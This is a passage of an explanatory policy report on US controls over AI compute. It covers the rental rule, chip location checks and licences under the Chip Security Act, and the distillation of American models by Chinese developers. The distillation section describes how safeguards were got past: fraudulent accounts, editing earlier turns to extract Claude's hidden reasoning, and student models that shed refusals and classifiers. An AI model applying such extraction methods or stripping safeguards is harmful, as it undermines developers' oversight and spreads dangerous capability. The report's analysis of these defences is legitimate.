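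An operator whose business depends on Chinese customers might therefore prefer to keep them and do without new American chips. Bridge and DayOne, two operators with close ties to ByteDance, hold 35 per cent of the combined capacity of the region's ten largest operators, according to Garcia Herrero. BIS could still penalise them by adding them to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals could be challenged, which may also encourage operators to resist the rule.

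The 90 days also give Chinese developers time to finish training models that they will keep. In that time, 15,000 B200s running at full speed could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, some 65 times as many as training DeepSeek-R1 took. At 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform about 26 times as many. Some companies were preparing before the rule appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) recounts a Reuters report of 12 November that Chinese firms were contacting data centres abroad to reserve Nvidia chips. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, and it is not clear how much capacity the companies secured.

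### The first weeks

By late November, data-centre operators in Asia were looking for customers to replace their Chinese ones. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, said operators with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". Stan (2026) notes in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that Jain named neither the sellers nor the buyers.

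Liquid Compute's price index shows that the rent for a B300, a newer Nvidia chip, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Most of that period was before the rule took effect, although a loss of Chinese demand could explain the 7 per cent drop. The rent was still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier, and new orders for B300s were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Chips are so scarce that many operators can probably find other tenants, which makes it cheaper for them to comply with the rule.

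Malaysia's government has begun to help enforce the rule. It told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply, according to Stan, and advised operators not to serve seven companies on the American blacklist (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*). The country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders are now reassessing projects that rely on Chinese demand.

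These effects on landlords and lenders have been observed, but there is no comparable evidence yet that a Chinese developer has lost access to its rented chips. Existing customers may be able to keep renting until February, or longer if their data centre gets a licence.

The effects on Chinese models are still forecasts. Moonshot usually takes about six months between major releases. It expects to take a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It might keep some access, because BIS could license some of its suppliers and it could still rent smaller numbers of chips.

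If Moonshot released a model every year instead of every six months, and each new model came as close to the leaders as before, it would be three months further behind its rivals on average. This is because the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. Just before a release, it would be six months further behind. The gap would grow more if losing the chips also made the models weaker.

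Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months for Chinese models generally, but that figure also reflects the limits of Chinese chips and American efforts to stop distillation. These causes will be hard to separate. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation. One person cited by The Business Times thought the new rule could delay the model into 2027.

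### What the rule leaves in place

The rule does not take back models that Chinese developers have already trained on rented chips. A developer that has copied the weights can run them elsewhere after its rental ends, and BIS does not require anyone to delete them. The rule also removes a never-enforced control on exporting model weights.

Developers can also improve the models they have. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (weights). The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If so, better methods can make up for part of the lost computing power.

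Other companies can run Chinese models too. The main licence requirement depends on where the data centre's customer is headquartered, so it does not appear to stop an American or Malaysian company from downloading a Chinese model and offering it to users on its own behalf. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American computing infrastructure is already helping these models spread. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy use Chinese models with downloadable weights, and that much of this use is hard to track.

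Chinese companies may also be able to buy chips. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales to China of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that this could let Chinese buyers get nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. By November, American policy was close to the reverse of what RAND had recommended, because it left a way to sell chips to China but put new limits on renting them.

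Data centres inside the United States are another gap. Supplying chips to an American company there is not an export, so BIS has few means of controlling who rents them. Tan predicted that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese customers towards American ones. That would suit RAND's proposal, because American companies would hold the chips and could cut off the customers. But Tan also thinks Chinese companies have preferred to rent elsewhere because American intelligence agencies can monitor them more easily in the United States.

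### Can the United States do this only once?

Tan's article also presents a case against using cloud controls too soon, which is that the government "can pull this lever only once". While Chinese developers depend on rented American chips, the United States can threaten to cut them off if their AI becomes more dangerous. Once cut off, they would find or build alternatives, and the threat would no longer work. Cutting them off early would give up that leverage for a small immediate gain and give China another reason to make its own chips.

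"Only once" is too strong if taken literally, because BIS can grant some licences, refuse others and change its policy later. In 2025, for example, the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, China responded with sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, and both countries then suspended the measures for a year. The suspension ends on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before the deadline for existing rentals. The United States could still grant licences in exchange for minerals before any data centre has to cut off a customer. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a middle path between bargaining with China and strict enforcement as the most likely outcome.

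Even so, a company that has nearly lost its computing power has good reason not to depend on the same source again. Whether or not the United States enforces the rule, it may have lost some of its leverage just by issuing it.

The claim about Chinese chips is weaker in the short term, because China was already trying to replace American ones. When the United States reopened H200 sales, the Chinese government reportedly made some companies buy domestic chips too and warned them not to buy foreign ones unless strictly necessary. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales did not appear to change China's plans, so the new rule may not change them much either.

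China's immediate problem is production. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55 to 75 per cent below the H100. Their makers also have to compete with phone and car companies for limited capacity at SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer. Losing rented chips will make Chinese developers want more domestic ones, but the extra demand cannot increase supply by February. Over five or ten years it could pay for new factories, and Tan's objection would then be stronger. Tang and Tran similarly warn that controls may end China's dependence on American technology sooner.

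Saving the threat for later also gives Chinese developers time to train more models. If the United States waits until one of those models is clearly dangerous, cutting off the chips may delay its successor but will not remove the model itself. Even this rule was slow. BIS was reviewing the rentals by early August, after Kimi K3 came out, but existing customers may be able to keep training until mid-February, more than six months later.

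## Chips already sold: location checks, attestation and remote disabling

The United States cannot switch off the chips covered by its rule on rented computing power, and officials often can't tell whether a chip is still in the building it was delivered to. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some way of verifying that advanced chips sold abroad have not gone to a forbidden destination. The Act would not require a way of disabling chips that have been diverted.

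A location check can show officials that a chip is probably in the wrong country, but the chip keeps working until someone seizes it. To disable it remotely, the manufacturer would have to build in a part that prevents the chip from running without permission.

### How many chips go astray

Smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). That is 30 times the number Tencent agreed to rent in Japan. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote a report on chip tracking with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

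The estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. Researchers use statistical models to estimate how much smuggling has gone undetected. If half of all smuggling is undetected, the true total is twice the known amount, but if 90 per cent is undetected, it is ten times that amount.

Some known smuggling cases are large. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used trade data and Chinese government records to trace other routes, including acquisitions by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. In March 2026 American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly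 diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smuggling was happening but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Feldgoise says the way companies sell chips makes smuggling easier. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. A country that has lost access to American chips could use the same routes to replace them.

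### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. His approval was the last one needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. The final wording, which negotiators had not published by 4 December, may differ from the committee's version.

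Under that version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The definition covers software, hardware, physical security and firmware (the low-level code that starts and controls a chip). Commerce could choose among inspections of the buyer's site, company statements about where their chips are, and location signals from the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) calls the company statements "attestations", but they are different from remote attestation, which the chip itself performs.

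The committee's version gives Commerce considerably more time than the original bill did:

| Step | Version of May 2025 | Version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within 1 year of enactment |
| Set up reporting of possible diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
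| Require stronger mechanisms | Commerce must do so if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may do so within 2 years of the assessment |

If the Act becomes law in December 2026, the basic requirement could take effect as late as December 2027 and a stronger one as late as December 2030, when many of the chips sold today would be near the end of their useful lives. The one-year deadline for the basic mechanisms is tighter. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods chosen because regulators could introduce them in about a year.

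Rehman, a blogger with no legal experience, also criticises the wording on inspections. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner might predict. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones so that nobody can move equipment out beforehand. Commerce could presumably correct this when it writes the detailed rules.

The bill has a larger gap for chips that are already abroad. Its requirement applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a chip that entered a Malaysian data centre in 2025 and never moved again seems to fall outside it. Smuggling that chip to China later would break the law, but the smugglers would be very unlikely to install a tracking mechanism first.

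### Proving which chip is answering

If officials ask a chip where it is, they first need to know that the reply comes from that chip and not from a computer pretending to be it. Remote attestation solves this problem in four steps:

1. During production, the manufacturer gives each chip a private key, which is a secret number stored in a protected area, and certifies the matching public key.
2. A verifier, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, sends the chip a new random number.
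3. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the firmware it is running, signs the fingerprint and the random number with its private key, and sends them back.
4. The verifier uses the certified public key to check the signature, then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware.

The random number prevents the owner from recording a genuine answer and sending it again later. The fingerprint shows whether someone has replaced the firmware.

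The protected area is usually part of a trusted execution environment, designed to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the server. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), citing the CSET report, notes that many recent AI chips have one, but not all the chips under export controls do. A chip without a protected key cannot get an equally secure one through an update, because the owner could copy a key stored in ordinary memory.

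Each chip's own key never leaves the chip, but the manufacturer holds the key that certifies every chip's key. An attacker who extracted one chip's key could impersonate that chip. Stealing the manufacturer's key would be worse, because the thief could forge credentials for any number of fake chips. A foreign government would also have to trust the manufacturer, and probably the manufacturer's government, to run the system honestly.

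This kind of attestation does not reveal where the chip is or who is using it. If the owner disconnects the chip from the network, it stops responding but keeps computing.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The delay before a chip answers can show how far away it might be, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the random number and starts a timer, then stops it when the signed answer arrives. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and light travels at *c*, the distance *d* between the server and the chip satisfies:

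*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid answer after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 6 / 2 = 900 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Any answer within 13 milliseconds would show this. The chip is probably much closer than 900 kilometres, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs some time to sign. A cautious verifier would ignore these delays and use the full speed of light, in case the owner has an unusually fast connection.

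A slow answer narrows down a chip's location much less. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres of the landmark, from the building next door to Shanghai. A chip's owner can add delay but cannot remove it, so a chip in Shanghai can't pass for one in Singapore as long as its key is secure. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes signal delay as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise.

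With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap. According to R Street, CSET's report considers networks of 39 to 500 landmarks. The report puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). At the speed of light, an error of this size corresponds to about a fifth of a millisecond in the round trip. The check could easily distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, but it would be less reliable for a building in northern Vietnam near the Chinese border.

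The chip can sign its answers using ordinary software, firmware or dedicated hardware. Software costs the least but is the least secure. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but manufacturers can't add it to chips they have already sold. CSET therefore recommends firmware, which manufacturers could update on existing chips that have a protected key. The owner still has to install the update. A legitimate data centre might do so to keep its warranty or qualify for its next order, but a smuggler has no reason to.

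The verifier also needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep such a record for every advanced chip exported, but would not require it to. Whoever runs the landmarks and keeps this record would know where much of the world's AI hardware is.

When an owner disconnects a chip, the landmarks get no reply and the chip keeps working. Officials could treat a missing reply as suspicious, and the bill requires a report if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. But some legitimate customers keep their machines off the internet, as the Pentagon does with its classified networks. Someone has to visit the unresponsive chips to tell which have been diverted, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources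 as extremely constrained.

### What CSET found

CSET compared five types of location check: visits by inspectors, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and signal delay. It judged them on whether officials could verify the result and repeat the check, and on how accurate and secure the method was. Only visits by inspectors and signal delay met all four criteria, because the other methods were not secure enough.

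The Chip Security Act could let companies comply by using inventory monitoring, which does not meet all four criteria. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets them all, which would leave companies a choice between signal delay and visits.

CSET compared these two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. This is a strong result if the simulation covers the realistic range of costs and smuggling rates, but it does not show how much smuggling either method would prevent. Feldgoise says the deterrent effect is "unknowable", though he expects signal delay to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Inspectors would still be useful for following up those leads.

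Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The November rule on rented chips deals with the second case, but it relies on the data centre to know its customers.

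### A licence that runs out

A chip with a time-limited licence would need regular permission to keep working, much as the Tarapur power station needed regular deliveries of fuel. The supplier would not have to send a signal to switch the chip off, because refusing to renew the licence would be enough. In a typical design:

1. The manufacturer builds the licensor's public key into the chip, along with a counter that the owner cannot reset.
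2. The chip generates a new random number, and the owner sends this to the licensor with the chip's identity.
3. The licensor decides whether to renew, perhaps after checking the chip's location. If it agrees, it signs a licence for that chip, that random number and a fixed amount of use.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds the new allowance to its counter.
5. The counter runs down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops.

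Slowing a chip down may be safer than stopping it, because a hospital or bank would have time to move its work elsewhere. The random number in step 2 keeps the owner from reusing a licence or moving it to another chip.

A licensed chip that loses contact stops working once its allowance is used up, whereas a chip that only proves its identity or location can work offline forever. The owner could carry new licences to the chip as small files on a memory stick, so a secure facility could use licensed chips without connecting them to the internet.

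The length of a licence limits how much computing a recipient can do after the supplier refuses to renew it. A cluster of 760 H100s, which would need about two months at full speed to train DeepSeek-R1, could do half of that work with 30 days left on its licences and about an eighth with a week left. But shorter licences need more renewals, and each renewal is another chance for a fault at the licensor to disable chips by mistake. The owner could also move its model weights to chips that don't need licences.

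Adding licences to chips already sold would be much harder than adding location checks. Manufacturers might be able to enforce a licence through firmware, but the owner would have to install an update whose main effect is to let someone else disable the chip. If the chip has no protected counter, the owner might also be able to restore an earlier allowance. It is probably too late to add licences to most chips sold so far.

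The manufacturer, a government or an international body could hold the licensing key. Designers could split the key so that several parties have to sign each licence, which would make it harder for any one of them to cut off a customer for its own reasons. A buyer who fears arbitrary withdrawal would probably want a share of the key, but could then block revocation after a real breach unless the others could outvote it.

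James Petrie, David Dalrymple and other researchers have proposed a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A separate secure processor would monitor the AI chip and check that its work follows agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The chip and processor would sit inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The parties to an agreement could update the rules later, so the same hardware could serve several purposes.

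Unlike a simple licence, the device could block a forbidden use and allow the rest, even offline. A country in breach might lose the ability to train large models but keep running its health service's model. However, the secure processor would have to recognise forbidden work reliably, and the enclosure would have to withstand years of tampering in a government's own laboratory. Manufacturers would also have to design all this into new chips.

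The Chip Security Act requires neither time-limited licences nor FlexHEG. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a House sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Newsroom America reports that the new bill would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and that a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

### The kill-switch dispute

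In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and Chinese officials warned the company against adding tracking features to its chips. In August, Nvidia responded to both Beijing and the American advocates of built-in controls, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them. It also denied that there could be a "'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*).

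Supporters can reply that a licence need not be secret, since the manufacturer could publish the design, tell every buyer about it and let outside experts test it. That would answer the objection to hidden access, but it wouldn't remove the risk of putting so much power in one key. A thief with the key could license smuggled chips, and an attacker who blocked renewals could disable data centres in many countries at once. Nvidia's argument is therefore a serious one against licences, but it is much weaker against location checks, which can't turn chips off.

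R Street argues that location checks create security risks. It says that opening a network path into the trusted execution environment would defeat the purpose of isolating it, and that attackers could overload the landmarks or interfere with the timing. The risk inside the chip depends on the design. An attacker has little to exploit if the protected area only signs a random number and returns it, but more if it also accepts remote commands or firmware changes. Attacks on the landmarks would mostly cause false alarms or missing answers, which would waste inspectors' time but not expose customers' data.

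The industry's other objection is that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that in private, Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

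Foster has an interest in this version, but Nvidia's own products support it. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that tracks the location of data-centre chips, and stressed that it has no kill switch (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*). The software, Fleet Intelligence, now monitors more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. The software uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

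This announcement is strong evidence that chips can be tracked when customers cooperate, but tracking may still be infeasible when they don't. The owners of the 100,000 chips under Fleet Intelligence agreed to the monitoring, and smugglers are thought to have brought more than four times as many chips into China in two years.

Supporters of the Act also argue that tracking would help American companies sell more chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety measures, says that without tracking, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and looser ones, which allow large-scale smuggling. If officials could check where chips were, they could approve more sales. An early text of the bill makes the same case, mentioning "larger shipments" for international partners (ETO AGORA, 2025, *Chip Security Act 2025*).

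China has continued to object, and in July 2026 it denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Its warnings about backdoors also suit its policy of replacing American chips with Chinese ones. But governments friendly to the United States could share the concern. In June 2026 Washington's order on Fable 5 cut off users in friendly countries within hours, and a licensing system could give Washington similar power over chips those countries had bought.

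Some sellers would accept tracking if it got them more chips. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin it would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. Buyers would probably want a larger concession, such as a lower price or access to a newer model, before they accepted a licence that could stop their chips.

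## Distillation: what stays after accounts are closed

Built-in licences might one day let a supplier stop a chip it has sold, but the supplier could not use them to tell whether the chip is training a model on answers from another company's model. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of doing this with Claude on a very large scale. Anthropic can cut off their access by closing their accounts, but they keep any answers they have saved and any models they have trained.

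AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and distillation is not illegal. The dispute is over distilling another company's models without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing ones.

### How a student learns

The developer first chooses prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as thousands of programming bugs to fix. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones, such as code that fails when run. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They used another OpenAI model to translate the answers and ended up with 10,750 training examples in two languages, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a reprint of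 a Reuters investigation.

The developer then trains the student to predict the teacher's answers, one token at a time. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss:

*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here *p* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. A token adds 2.3 to the loss if the student assigned it a probability of 10 per cent, but only 0.1 if it assigned 90 per cent. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written. The developer tests the student on new problems and can collect more examples from the teacher where the student still does badly.

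This last round of training can take very little compute. The Shanghai researchers started from Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that Alibaba had already trained. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so if each of the 10,750 examples was 5,000 tokens long, one pass through them would take about 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft superintelligence treaty would leave unmonitored, could do that in about 25 minutes at full speed.

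A teacher model can also score the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. A strong hosted model can provide those scores. After access is cut off, scoring is harder to continue than training on the teacher's saved answers, because saved answers can train many students but each new attempt needs a new score.

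### What the student picks up

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its January 2025 paper on the R1 model. It trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and another by large-scale reinforcement learning alone. The distilled copy solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for the other copy and 79.8 per cent for R1. Distillation thus brought the model close to the far larger R1, at least on problems with answers that are easy to check. DeepSeek cautioned that going beyond the best existing models would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

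Student models learn more when they are trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and developers usually show customers only a summary of it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks, in which students trained on the exact reasoning did better than students trained on summaries. Both groups also had a little reinforcement learning, which did not close the gap.

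Distillation can improve a model in subjects beyond those of the prompts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes internal research in which distillation helped a model towards dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even though the examples contained little about either subject. The student model probably already had some of the relevant facts from its earlier training and learned to reason better with them. Distillation is a poor way to acquire the facts themselves, since a few thousand worked mathematics problems contain almost nothing about virology. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

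According to Anthropic, Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student either. Some of them, such as the classifiers that check requests to Fable 5, are separate systems on Anthropic's servers. Claude's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the model, but a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to include refusals. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5, but it can't add one to a student on somebody else's computers. For a supplier trying to keep dangerous capabilities below a fixed level, the student may therefore be worse than the account it came from.

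### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers and false identities.

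The exchanges were split unevenly among the three companies. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, about four fifths of the total, and concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million covered those skills as well as data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek had about 150,000, less than 1 per cent. It used some to grade answers and others to answer politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept.

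Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still monitoring MiniMax's distillation campaign. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. This suggests that the answers it had saved from the old model were not enough, and that it highly valued continuing access to the best teacher model.

By September the counts were much larger:

| Developer | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count |
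|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given | |

These numbers do not measure how much each developer learned. Z.AI, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude, and Moonshot showed its customers Claude's replies as if they came from its own model, so part of their traffic also served customers. Better detection may explain some of the growth since February.

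Anthropic has an interest in making the accusation, because it competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls. It says it traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders cannot check those records. Other evidence makes the general accusation credible. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign that began in early July to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked users involved in that campaign to Moonshot.

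The February accusation also drew some mockery from commentators who pointed to Anthropic's own record of collecting data, including a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). The complaint about double standards is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the three companies did what Anthropic says.

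At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials told Chinese regulators that some of this collecting might be intellectual property theft. The regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but they made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited by AsiaOne. Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them in November about their reliance on American models.

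### How much do Chinese models owe to American ones?

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published its findings on 17 November 2026. The documents show distillation spreading from university experiments into ordinary industrial work, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had trained smaller Qwen models on foreign-language examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described training a smaller model on plans that GPT-4o had written for teams of AI agents.

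The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, although its documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. Chinese military researchers have also trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A supplier whose terms forbid military use cannot enforce them on a model it did not train and does not run.

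The documents are good evidence that the practice is common, since the people doing it wrote most of them, but much weaker evidence of how far the leading Chinese models depend on it. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason those models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and each side has a reason to prefer its own account.

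The size of the campaigns doesn't show how much the developers gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but 14 times as many as the examples in the Shanghai project. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these developers collected. But a developer with a weak base model could collect millions of answers and gain little. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

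### Closing accounts and hiding the reasoning

Closing accounts has not worked well by itself. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to other accounts. Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with Claude, as SenseTime did, and sellers can keep offering them after Anthropic has closed every account involved.

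Anthropic has therefore tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training. By September Claude was summarising its reasoning before it replied, and Fable 5.1 stopped new API users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, estimates from early evidence that these changes have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range.

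OpenAI made a similar change. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra but 0.2 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. The figures come from OpenAI's 20 November report, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, and cover only the methods OpenAI thought to test. Distillers will look for others. Anthropic's percentages are similarly limited, because the company can count only the extraction it detects.

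Even a 99 per cent reduction may leave a determined developer with plenty of exchanges to train on. If it applied evenly to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, about 1.5 million exchanges would remain. They would probably be less useful for training the student model than before, though, if they contained summaries instead of the full reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning also harms honest customers. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive. The supplier has in effect withdrawn part of the service from everyone because it could not reliably identify the users it wanted to exclude. Anthropic had the same difficulty in June, when it could not distinguish foreign users of Fable 5 from American ones.

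Anthropic had not seen any attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its preview version, which only selected partners can use. Restricting access from the start seems to protect a capability that a supplier considers too dangerous to spread much better than trying to withdraw it from the public later.

### Losing a teacher

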